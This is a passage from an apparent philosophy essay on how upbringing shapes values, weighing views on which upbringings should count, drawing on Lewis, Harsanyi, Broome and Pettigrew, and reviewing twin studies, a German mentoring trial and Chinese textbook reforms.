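|---|---|
| Strict religious school | Strict religious school |
| Severe poverty | Liberal education, kindness programme |
| Liberal education | Liberal education, kindness programme |
| Kindness programme | Liberal education, kindness programme |

Four upbringings can form fifteen non-empty sets, and only two of them pass. One contains liberal education and the kindness programme, and the other contains only the strict religious school. Any set that includes poverty fails because nobody approves of poverty. The set containing only liberal education fails because its graduates would also admit the kindness programme.

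So the condition rules out many upbringings, but it gives no way to choose between Ruth's teachers and Hugh's. It also favors any upbringing that makes people approve of it. A school could qualify by teaching every pupil that all other schools corrupt the young. Growing up poor might count as legitimate if enough people who had gone hungry as children believed that hunger builds character, as some do.

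Tomas's approval would break the tie in favour of liberal education and the kindness programme, but his own upbringing belongs to neither set. If his judgment is good enough to decide which upbringings have authority, it is odd to deny authority to his other values because he had the wrong upbringing.

A coherentist, who thinks that beliefs support one another without a separate foundation, will not find this very alarming. Nobody can check their memory without relying on it at some point, yet nobody concludes that memory is worthless. People can also use some of the values they were raised with to revise others. Many parents who grew up thinking it right to beat children later decided against it because they cared about what beating did to children.

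The reply shows that people can reason about E without a neutral starting point, but their conclusions will still depend on where they start. If each person selects E by their own reflection, Ruth's E will include her school, and the legitimate-upbringing view will give her the same values as the actual-upbringing view. If a philosopher selects E for everyone, the philosopher's upbringing determines whose values have authority, and Ruth can reasonably ask why that upbringing should determine this.

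Some exclusions avoid this problem because people from every background agree on them. In the invented table, all four people reject severe poverty, including the one who grew up in it. Real agreement is messier, but nearly everyone could accept a rule that excluded starvation and torture without first deciding whether Hugh or Ruth had the better school. The view is therefore much easier to defend as a veto on the worst upbringings than as a way of choosing the best. As a veto, though, it is less useful, because most disputes about upbringing concern less extreme cases.

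A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can say that some upbringings make people better at recognizing what matters. Two sets may both be self-endorsing, but at most one can be right where they conflict. On this account, there is a fact about what belongs to E, and the circularity makes it hard to find out. The difficulty is still serious, because Ruth's teachers are realists too.

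### Old birds and poultry-keepers

C. S. Lewis, a moral realist, held in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that the world's moral traditions had broadly recognized one objective morality, which he called the Tao. He feared that a future generation might have the scientific power to give its descendants whatever values it liked. He called the few people who would exercise this power the conditioners.

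Carlsmith, who discusses the book in an essay series on control over future values, explains that Lewis did not object to all moral education. Lewis compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, because the teachers answered to the same morality that they passed on. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country is like the grown bird if he believes it himself, but like the poultry-keeper if he doesn't believe it and finds it useful for sons to think so.

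None of the tests in the table includes this distinction. If Lena's psychologists believed that people owe one another kindness, and tried to live that way themselves, Lewis might have accepted them as old birds with an unusually good method. If they only wanted to reduce the cost of prisons, they were, in his terms, poultry-keepers. Lena could have turned out the same in either case. The psychologists' motives are evidence about the relationship between the generations, but not about whether her values have authority.

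Lewis also gave a version of the circularity argument. The conditioners might want to act from duty, but they have to decide whether later generations should have a sense of duty at all. "Duty itself is up for trial," he wrote, "it cannot also be the judge." Lewis concluded that without a belief in objective value, any power over other people's values is tyranny.

Carlsmith objects that this conclusion, even if correct, would not be evidence that objective values exist, and would only make their absence frightening. It would also condemn far too many people, since parents, friends and artists shape other people's values all the time.

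Carlsmith thinks a person can be both the judge and the one on trial. People who could switch from loving joy and beauty to loving rocks and cruelty can decide against it because they don't want a world of rocks and cruelty. They can do this without being confused about where their values came from. This is the coherentist reply again, and it has the same limit, since Ruth can use the same reasoning to keep valuing obedience, because people would disobey if she stopped.

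Carlsmith grants that anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral truths, have trouble distinguishing moral teaching from conditioning. They can try to limit themselves to helping others see what follows from values those people already have. But Carlsmith sees a small child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so there may be no answer to whether a toddler is secretly a follower of Ayn Rand who would despise being taught to share.

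Carlsmith distinguishes between creating a new person who will have certain values and changing the values of someone who already exists, against their wishes. Only the second overrides anyone's values. Schooling falls between these cases. Lena already existed when the nursery took her in, but she had few values to override. Ruth was a teenager starting to have doubts when her teachers punished her for them, so her school came closer to overriding her values.

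Carlsmith also distinguishes having values that somebody else intended from being unfree. If a powerful being had made you because you would end up with your present goals, you could still leave your job or join a circus just as easily. Mele discusses a similar claim by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, about parents who conceive a child so that he will do a particular thing thirty years later. Fischer thinks their plan doesn't affect whether he is responsible for doing it. If that is right, Lena's kindness is no less hers than the kindness of someone who picked it up by chance from good-natured neighbours.

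Carlsmith still thinks the method matters, including whether people consent, understand what is happening and can leave. Presenting someone with a thought experiment is very different from rewiring their brain, even if both lead to the same opinion. Realists have reason to agree, since the truth of Christianity would not justify an inquisition. Children can't give the consent that would make most adult cases acceptable, and parents can't solve this by refusing to influence them. If nobody had taught Lena to be kind, luck, advertisers and other children would have shaped her character, also without her consent.

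## The view that all possible upbringings should be combined

On the combination view, no single upbringing determines what a person values, because nobody chooses their upbringing. Lena didn't choose her nursery, and Tomas didn't choose to grow up hungry. Someone who holds this view asks what the person would value after each possible upbringing, idealizes the results and combines them. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. If w(e) is the weight on upbringing e, and the weights add up to 1, the person's values are the sum of w(e) × R(f(g, e)) over every e.

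The closest precedent is the work of the economist John Harsanyi, who treated upbringing as an input to a single function that everyone shares. He did this to compare the welfare of different people, not to combine one person's possible upbringings.

### One function for everybody

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) shows that people compare one another's welfare all the time, such as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Many economists thought such comparisons were meaningless because nobody can observe another person's mind directly. But utilitarians need them because they add together different people's gains and losses.

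Harsanyi's solution begins with the causes of people's tastes. Your friends would enjoy the same concert to different degrees, and Harsanyi attributes the difference to genetic make-up, education and life experience. Let x stand for a person's circumstances, such as being at the concert, and let r stand for a complete list of the causes that shaped their tastes. Two people with the same r would respond to x in the same way, because nothing else could make them differ. One utility function, U(x, r), therefore covers everyone. To decide who gets the ticket, you put each friend's r into U and see whose utility would rise the most.

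In the reaction-norm model, r is the pair (g, e). U(x, r) contains more information than the value mapping f, because f only gives each version's values, while U puts every version of every person on one scale.

Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about U and will often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He imagined people who claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't move him. He might be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought few important decisions depend on such hard cases. But they are the normal case for the combination view, which requires comparing versions of a person who grew up in very different worlds.

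Preferences over pairs of x and r are called extended preferences. For example, you might prefer being a music lover at a concert to being a football fan at a match. Harsanyi argued that everyone has the same extended preferences once r includes all the causes of people's tastes. Economists who trusted only evidence about preferences could then compare different people's welfare. A shared ranking would also be very useful to the combination view, since it would allow comparisons of upbringings that didn't depend on anyone's upbringing.

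### Causes and objects

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't follow, because U describes how r causes people to have preferences about x, not what preferences anyone has about r.

In one of Broome's examples, a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. Their utility is the logarithm of comfort times their age divided by 100, plus the logarithm of excitement times the remaining weight. Dividing the whole formula by age/100 gives a second formula that represents exactly the same preferences at every age. With 60 units of comfort, 40 of excitement and natural logarithms, the formulas give these figures:

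| Age | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.81 | 12.70 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

Utility rises with age in one column and falls in the other, so neither column shows whether the person likes getting older. Age only determines which preferences they have. Broome therefore writes such functions with a semicolon, as U(x; r), to separate what people have preferences about (x) from what causes those preferences (r). Similarly, a function that predicts what someone would want after a secure or a threatened childhood doesn't show which childhood they would prefer to have had.

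The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed that the description of people's options should include whatever causes their preferences to differ. He thought their preferences would then be identical. Broome calls this "a fantasy", because thinking about a cause doesn't free anyone from its influence. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference, and adding the causes of both sets of tastes to the description changes neither person's preference.

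Broome considers another argument for agreement. If you took on all of somebody's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would be left, so how good that life would be can't depend on who is imagining it. Broome accepts this, but for it to show that people must agree, each pair of lives must have a correct ranking, and rational, well-informed people must always prefer the better life. He doubts that there is a correct ranking of the academic's life and the adviser's, since people can reasonably give different weights to knowledge and money.

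Whether Broome is right matters because, without a shared ranking, anyone who ranks or weights upbringings does so with preferences that came from their own upbringing. Mongin found that some versions of Harsanyi's theory give a formula for adding up welfare that depends on the observer, and that the causal account can remove this dependence. Broome thinks people can compare welfare, but concludes in *Extended preferences* (1998) that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

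### Preferring to be someone else

It may seem odd to have a preference about being another person. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) discusses Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. But she knows she can't be Laurence, so it isn't obvious what she is preferring. One suggestion is to imagine that she has amnesia and ask which of the two she would rather turn out to be.

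Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. They compare Makena's preference to a belief in an example by the philosopher John Perry. Perry is in a supermarket and knows that somebody is spilling sugar, but he only tidies up when he realizes that he is the one doing it. To describe what he learned, we have to specify both a possible world and who he is in it. Preferences can have the same structure. Makena can prefer a world centred on herself to one centred on Laurence even though she knows that she is Makena, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing they won't recover.

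So extended preferences make sense, but Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ. Any ranking of lives for everyone would have to combine them, and this can go badly wrong. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer plan W to plan Z for their own life. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and would rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. A ranking that respects all of these preferences goes round in a circle:

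Olga under W > Olga under Z > Neil under W > Neil under Z > Olga under W

The circle arises because Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, disagree about each other's lives. Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would want them to go unfulfilled even if they were her own.

One could prevent this by requiring rational people to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life. Greaves and Lederman argue that the usual standards of rationality don't require this. A stronger standard could require rational people never to contradict the facts about who is better off. But if two people still had opposite preferences about a pair of lives, there could be no fact about which life was better. In a whole country, somebody will probably think that education makes a life worse, so nobody could say that an educated life was better. A standard that guaranteed complete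 agreement would be circular, because it would define welfare and rational preferences in terms of each other.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is another problem for this view. Arrow showed that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

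### Several selves in one life

Preferences may be easier to combine within one person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he cared about. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and bases the person's decisions on a weighted average of those selves' utilities.

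In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. With her present values, police work has a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then have a utility of 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change.

If we leave out her past selves and let α be the weight on her present self, police work has an overall value of 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation has a value of 5. Aneri should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, police work has a value of 4.75, so she should choose conservation.

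Pettigrew defends averaging on the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. If a proposal isn't a weighted average of the selves' views, some alternative is closer to all of them. This still leaves many possible compromises. In the running example, the three upbringings lead to weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on group cohesion, and every number from 0.2 to 0.9 is a weighted average of these. The argument rules out 0.95 but allows weights on either side of 0.5, the threshold for supporting the restrictive law.

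### Selves that never exist

Pettigrew's average for each option includes only the selves that would exist if Aneri chose it. If she goes into conservation, the police officer she might have become never exists and gets no weight. The combination view gives weight to such selves, and this can change the decision. In Pettigrew's figures, Aneri's police self would give conservation a utility of 1. Suppose her present self still has three quarters of the weight, and the police self has the other quarter whichever job she takes. The value of conservation then falls from 5 to 4, while police work stays at 4.75, so Aneri should join the police rather than go into conservation.

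In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew gives two reasons to take other selves into account when making a decision. Future selves have to live with the decision, and past selves may have made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. Neither reason applies to the person one would have been after a different childhood.

Probability can't supply the weights for combining upbringings either. Someone who isn't sure how their values will change can weight each possible future by how likely it is, but an adult usually knows which upbringing they had, so all the others have a probability of roughly zero.

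### Five ways to combine three upbringings

In the running example, assume that R has already corrected what it can, leaving the figures at 0.2 after a secure upbringing, 0.6 after a threatened one and 0.9 after indoctrination.

| Rule | Result | Restrictive law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.567 | Backs it |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.43 | Opposes it |
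| Equal weights without indoctrination | (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4 | Opposes it |
| Majority of upbringings | Two of the three back it | Backs it |
| Only what all three agree on | They disagree | No verdict |

The first two rows differ only in their weights. The person opposes the law once the secure upbringing has more than about 45 percent of the weight, if the threatened and indoctrinating upbringings split the rest equally.

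The last two rules avoid averaging but have other problems. Majority rule can produce a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose the secure version ranks three laws A, B, C, the threatened version ranks them B, C, A, and the indoctrinated version ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Unanimity never produces a cycle if each version's own ranking is consistent, but like the shared partial ordering, it doesn't rank options whose order depends on upbringing.

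### Where the weights could come from

Weighting all upbringings equally requires deciding how finely to divide them, and that decision can change the result even when nothing about the person changes. If the secure upbringing is split into one in the city and one in the country, and both lead to a weight of 0.2, the average across the four upbringings is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.475, so the person opposes the law. The two-to-one majority in favour also becomes a tie.

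Pettigrew faces a related problem, since his theory's results can also depend on how finely one describes the possibilities. He recommends adding detail until the description includes everything that any of the selves cares about. Someone who holds the combination view could borrow this idea and count upbringings as different only if they lead to different values. But if the city childhood led to 0.19 and the country childhood to 0.21, they would count separately and the average would again be 0.475, so the result would depend on a difference too small for anyone to notice.

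Treating upbringing as continuous doesn't settle how to weight different upbringings. Suppose childhoods differ only in family income, from 1,000 to 100,000 a year. If every amount of income gets the same weight, families with less than 10,000 get about 9 percent of the total. If every doubling of income gets the same weight, they get half. Both methods are even-handed in their own way, and nothing about childhood makes either one correct.

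One could instead weight upbringings by how many children actually have them. The result would then depend on birth rates, and a government could give indoctrination more influence over everyone's values by indoctrinating more children. Weighting by everyone who has ever lived would give a great deal of influence to farming villages from centuries ago. One could also give more weight to upbringings that resemble the person's own. This may be the most natural choice, but it moves the combination view towards the actual-upbringing view, and somebody still has to decide how quickly the weight should fall as resemblance decreases.

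Taking "all possible upbringings" literally is worse. For every childhood that would lead someone to give cohesion a weight of 0.2, one can perhaps imagine another, however bizarre, that would lead to 0.8. If all upbringings pair up this way and the two in each pair get equal weight, everyone's average is exactly 0.5. Nobody would then have a view on the law, or on anything else that upbringing could reverse. To avoid this, one has to exclude the stranger upbringings or give them very little weight, which requires some test of which upbringings are acceptable.

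### How much each version cares

The averages above also assume that every version of the person cares equally about the whole question. A weight of 0.2 on cohesion measures how much a person values cohesion relative to freedom, but not how much they care about politics overall.

Suppose each version's gain from the law is the amount by which its weight on cohesion exceeds 0.5. The secure version loses 0.3, the threatened version gains 0.1 and the indoctrinated version gains 0.4, for a total gain of 0.2. If the secure version cares twice as much about politics as the others, its loss doubles to 0.6 and the total becomes a loss of 0.1. Broome's objection also applies here, because doubling the secure version's utilities doesn't change its preferences. We therefore can't tell from preferences alone which total is right.

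Pettigrew discusses several ways to put different selves' utilities on one scale. One of these, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who imagines worse and worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the zero point, so the utility of a lemon ice cream goes up, although Michael doesn't want it any more than before. People who grew up in danger might well have more vivid ideas of the worst that could happen, so the rule could distort the comparison across upbringings that the combination view needs.

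Pettigrew prefers to rely on a person's ability to compare differences. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two such judgments are enough to put her old and new utilities on one scale. But she can make these judgments only because she remembers her old values. Nobody remembers both a secure and a threatened version of the same childhood, so this method can't be used to compare merely possible selves.

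Somebody else could try to estimate how much each version cares, as you might with your friends and the concert ticket. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a model for rough comparisons that leaves some pairs of people or psychological states unranked, which is probably more realistic than ranking every pair. An observer using it could judge that a starving version of someone was worse off than a contented one, but might be unable to rank the secure and threatened versions, which would leave the combined verdict on the law undetermined.

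### Results that no version wants

A person might most want to live in Oslo after one upbringing and in Cape Town after another. The midpoint between the two cities is near Lake Chad, where neither version of the person wants to live. To combine their preferences, one should average how much each version would like each place, rather than average the places themselves. If both versions prefer Oslo to Lake Chad, any average of their utilities will also rank Oslo higher.

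That works when the versions have the same beliefs. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would give the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75 percent sure that it is the kind of film they like, so each expects a utility of 1 from going, compared with 0 for staying at home. But the average of their utilities is −1 for either film, so the combined utilities favour staying at home even though both want to go. Two versions of one person could easily be in the same position, since upbringing affects beliefs as well as values.

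Personal attachments cause a deeper problem. The woman in the fishing village loves one particular boat and one particular brother. If she could have had a thousand upbringings and only one included the boat, weighting them all equally reduces the boat's importance to a thousandth of what it is to her. The attachments of her other versions shrink in the same way. Only the preferences that most versions share stay strong, such as wanting food, company and something to do.

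To avoid this, one could ask each version what it would want for someone in her position, with her history and her attachments, which again makes these extended preferences. If the other versions all defer to her about her own life, the combination reproduces her actual values. If they don't defer, they can outvote her about her own brother.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve suggests that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, be one that each person can recognize as covering what they want and giving those things the importance they give them. The combination view would often fail this condition. For example, someone who gives cohesion a weight of 0.2 will not recognize a combined weight of 0.567 as the importance they give it.

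### Accidents of birth

Combining is still attractive because it treats accidents of birth impartially. Nobody deserves a secure or frightening childhood, so it can seem arbitrary that a person's good, or their position on a law, should depend on which family raised them. Harsanyi used a similar idea to judge whole societies. He thought a moral judgment between two social systems is one that a person would make if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. People who hold the combination view extend this to upbringings, and ask us to judge as if we had an equal chance of having had any of them.

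The comparison is weaker than it looks. In Harsanyi's case, other people occupy the other positions, and the judge's decision affects how well off they are. Being impartial means not favouring oneself over them. The versions of a person that other upbringings would have produced do not exist, so they cannot be treated unfairly.

Averaging makes the most sense before an upbringing has happened. Suppose a baby has an equal chance of growing up in the fishing village or in Singapore, and a grandmother must decide now whether to leave her a boat or money for university. The grandmother should give equal weight to what each version of the child would want. But someone who holds the actual-upbringing view would give her the same advice, because she doesn't yet know which upbringing will be the actual one. Once the child has grown up in the village, uncertainty is no longer a reason to consider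 what the Singapore version would have wanted.

The case for impartiality is stronger when a decision affects other people. A voter who had a secure childhood has good reason to consider how the restrictive law looks to people who grew up under threat, since it will apply to them too. But the voter can learn this by asking actual people who grew up that way, rather than by imagining a different upbringing of their own.

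## How much values change with upbringing

The four views about which upbringings count give different answers only for values that change with upbringing, and the steeper a value's reaction norm, the more the answers can differ. Nobody has measured this slope directly. The evidence comes from studies of twins, children who got a mentor by lottery, and people who grew up under different textbooks, governments and economic conditions.

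### Why heritability is not the slope

If conservatism is 40 percent heritable, it doesn't follow that upbringing can affect only the other 60 percent. Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). He was writing during a dispute over the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that the gap in scores between black and white Americans must be partly genetic.

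In Lewontin's analogy, if two men each lay bricks, we can count the bricks to see how much of the wall each one built, but we can't divide the wall this way if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Genes and environments work together like the mixer and the bricklayer, so it is meaningless to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Heritability concerns only the *variation* between people, so it depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains.

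Of the two invented people from earlier, one has a weight on group cohesion of 0.2 after a secure childhood and 0.6 after a threatened one, and the other has 0.4 after either. Suppose that half a population has the first genotype and half has the second, and that danger in childhood runs from 0 (secure) to 1 (threatened). The first genotype's weight rises in a straight line with danger, so the two genotypes have the same weight at a danger of 0.5. In each row of the table, half the children with each genotype grow up at one of two levels of danger and half at the other.

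| Levels of danger | Steep genotype | Flat genotype | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 82% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.75 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 82% |

In the first row, the genotypes' averages are 0.25 and 0.4. The variance between those averages is 0.0056 and the total variance is 0.0069, so the heritability is 82 percent. In the second row, both genotypes average 0.4, so the heritability is zero. The genes and reaction norms are the same in all three rows, and only the range of childhoods differs. The first and third rows have the same heritability, although the flat genotype is the more group-minded of the two in the first row and the less group-minded in the third.

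If everyone had a perfectly secure childhood, the heritability would be 100 percent, because only genes would differ. But a threatened childhood would have tripled the steep genotype's weight. Lewontin gives a medical example of why it is a mistake to infer from high heritability that the environment can't change a trait. Some disorders of metabolism are wholly genetic in the ordinary range of environments, but doctors can treat them by changing the environment, such as by putting a child with phenylketonuria on a special diet.

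Giving everybody the same childhood doesn't necessarily make people more alike. In the first row, the total variance would rise from 0.0069 to 0.01 if all the children grew up with a danger of 0, because the two genotypes differ most at that level.

A study of one population would reveal more if the lines were parallel, and Lewontin thought researchers often assumed without evidence that they were. He cited an experiment in which Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky raised fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed.

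Heritability can also include effects that most people would call social. Lewontin traces a path from genes for skin colour to discrimination in hiring and then to lower income, which would appear in a statistical analysis as the heritability of "economic success". The same could happen with values. If adults treat tall boys as leaders, and tall boys therefore come to care more about status, part of their concern for status will count as heritable, though it wouldn't in a society that ignored height.

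### Twins' values

Twin studies estimate heritability without examining any genes. Identical twins have essentially the same genotype, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

Suppose that the correlation for some value is 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The difference of 0.2 reflects half of the genetic variation, so the heritability is 0.4. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.1 for the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children from one home alike apart from their genes. The remaining 0.5 of the variation is the non-shared environment, which covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including separate friends, chance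 events and measurement error.

Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. They grouped the results using four broad types of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Self-transcendence is concern for other people and the wider world, and its opposite, self-enhancement, is concern for one's own success and power. Openness to change covers independence and novelty, and its opposite, conservation, covers security, tradition and conformity. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

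That is a wide range, and the lower end would be lower still if it included estimates too small to reach significance. Two studies of children give a better idea of the typical result. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, gave a questionnaire to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. They estimated a heritability of 34 percent for a child's position between conservation and openness, and 49 percent for position between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. *Values in middle childhood* covers 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, who answered a picture-based survey. It estimated heritabilities of 29 percent for self-transcendence, 31 percent for conservation and 47 percent for self-enhancement. Openness to change didn't fit this pattern. In all the cases with figures given here, the non-shared environment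 and error accounted for the rest of the variation, and the shared home accounted for none of it.

The remaining 50 to 70 percent includes measurement error as well as the effects of experience, because seven-year-olds don't answer surveys very consistently. If 30 percent of the variation in their answers were noise, a heritability of 34 percent would correspond to 49 percent for the children's stable values, and the non-shared environment's share would fall from 66 percent to 51 percent.

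Twin studies can also count the effects of upbringing as genetic. Suppose a strict home makes anxious children value obedience and has no effect on bold ones. Identical twins in a strict home will react alike, because they are equally anxious, while fraternal twins often won't. This difference between the two kinds of twins raises the estimated heritability, although none of these children would have valued obedience if raised in a relaxed home. The anxious and bold children have reaction norms with different slopes, and such cases matter most for working out what a person would have valued after another childhood.

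Teaching by parents can also be hard to distinguish from genetic inheritance. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a post about IQ research on the blog theinfinitesimal, explains that when the two would pass on a trait in similar patterns, researchers need data on separated families, such as adoptive ones, to tell them apart.

### Families within a culture

The weak effect of the shared home needs explaining, because parents put a lot of effort into teaching values. Twin studies can detect the effect of a home when there is one. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (2020) pools 193,518 twins from 16 countries and attributes 31 percent of the variation in how far people got in education to the shared environment. In countries such as Germany and Israel, then, knowing which ordinary home a child grew up in apparently adds little to a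 prediction of the child's broad priorities, once genes are taken into account.

Twin studies are much less informative about differences between cultures. A twin study can measure only the effects of things that differ between the families in it, and families in one country share much of their schooling, law, religion, media and physical safety. For example, nearly every family in a Finnish town teaches its children Finnish, so a twin study there would find hardly any variation in language for the family to explain, even though the language a child speaks depends entirely on where the child grows up.

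An invented example shows how large the difference could be. In each of two countries, the weight people place on cohesion has a variance of 0.01, half due to genetic differences, half to the non-shared environment, and none to the shared environment. But the average weight is 0.3 in one country and 0.6 in the other, purely because children grow up differently there. If researchers pool equal numbers of twins from both countries, the difference between the averages adds 0.0225 to the variance. Twins grow up in the same country, so this counts as shared environment, which now explains 69 percent of the total. Pooling the twins changes no child's values, but it lowers the heritability from 50 percent to 15 percent.

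Real samples rarely include such contrasts. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, by Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, cites an analysis of essentially all twin studies from 1958 to 2012. Western populations supplied 94 percent of the twin pairs, with almost 60 percent from the United States, Britain and Australia and 25 percent from the Nordic countries. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 4 percent, and the rest of the world supplied 2 percent.

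Uchiyama and colleagues argue that culture affects heritability in two main ways. One is that when a practice spreads until everyone has it, people's environments become more alike, so genes explain more of the differences that remain. Their best example is reading. Among Australian children in kindergarten, where literacy lessons were compulsory, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84. Among Swedish and Norwegian children at the same stage, who had no lessons yet, it was 0.33, because some parents taught their children to read at home and others didn't. A year later, when the Scandinavian children had started formal lessons and their schooling had become much more uniform, it was 0.79.

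Culture can also hide or expose the effect of a gene. Genes for pale skin raise the risk of skin cancer considerably in sunny places, but less where everyone wears sunscreen. Genes can matter more when norms loosen. The heritability of how many children people have rose sharply in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, probably because people had become freer to choose. Similarly, if a village requires everyone to attend church, some differences in people's inclination to be devout won't show in their behavior until the rule lapses.

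Uchiyama and colleagues therefore predict that heritability will usually be higher in culturally uniform societies, except where the culture strongly hides genetic differences. They mostly offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is correct, a high heritability for values may mean that children in a country have much the same upbringing, or that they are free to follow their temperaments, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

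### A year with a mentor

An experimenter can learn more about the slope by changing children's surroundings at random. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, did this with a German mentoring programme called Balu und Du. They recruited families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven to nine. The 590 families in the main comparison had a low income, little education or a single parent. The researchers chose 212 by lottery and passed their addresses to the programme, and the other 378 served as controls.

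The mentors were mostly university students. A mentor typically spent one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. On average, each pair met about 23 times, for a total of 92 hours.

The researchers combined three measures of what they call prosociality. The children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and children they didn't know, including one who lived in an African country without their parents. They also said how far they agreed with statements such as "One can trust other people", and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. After the programme, the children chosen for it scored 27.3 percent of a standard deviation higher than the controls, even though about a quarter of those chosen never got a mentor. The researchers estimate an effect of about 40 percent of a standard deviation for those who got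 one. Two years later, the difference between the chosen children and the controls was still 21.7 percent of a standard deviation.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 27.3 percent means that a randomly chosen child from the mentoring group would outscore a randomly chosen control about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if mentoring had no effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that reviews social programmes, describes the effect as small. But 92 hours of mentoring, a small part of a childhood, was enough to close the gap between these children and a comparison group from better-off homes.

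The effect was larger for children whose own mothers were less prosocial. The reaction norm therefore seems to be steeper where children have less prosocial company and flatter where they already have plenty. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the effect to the mentor's example and another 20 percent to more time in conversation, games and similar activities. This breakdown is less certain than the main result because they assigned mentors at random but did not separately assign good examples or conversation.

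The mentoring had no detectable effect on the children's patience or willingness to take risks. The mentors were more generous than the mothers but hardly differed from them in these two traits. The trial therefore didn't test how children's patience responds to a more patient companion, and the result doesn't show that either trait is fixed.

The trial has other limits. All the families volunteered. The mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which could have biased their ratings. However, the difference in those ratings was the weakest of the three and not statistically significant. About 15 percent of the families dropped out before the first follow-up and another 16 percent before the second, though the researchers found no sign that this skewed the comparison.

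*Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2025), a later study of the programme, found that children with a place in it were 20 percent more likely to enter the academic track at school. This makes it harder to tell why the earlier effect on values lasted, because children who enter the academic track also get different classmates and teachers, who may also influence them.

Other programmes have had worse results. In 1978, Joan McCord reported on men who had received counselling as boys in Massachusetts some thirty years earlier, also by random assignment. They had done worse than the controls in several ways, including drinking and repeated crime. So contact with a well-meaning adult doesn't reliably move children in the direction the adult intends.

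### New textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school politics textbooks in one group of provinces after another. The government openly wanted them to shape students' outlook, and the education ministry spoke of forming "a correct worldview". In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed almost 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009.

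In a province that switched during those years, the older students had used the old books and the younger students had used the new ones. Age alone might explain a difference between them, so the researchers also looked at students of the same ages from provinces that didn't change books in that period. They treated only the difference that remained after accounting for age and province as an effect of the textbooks.

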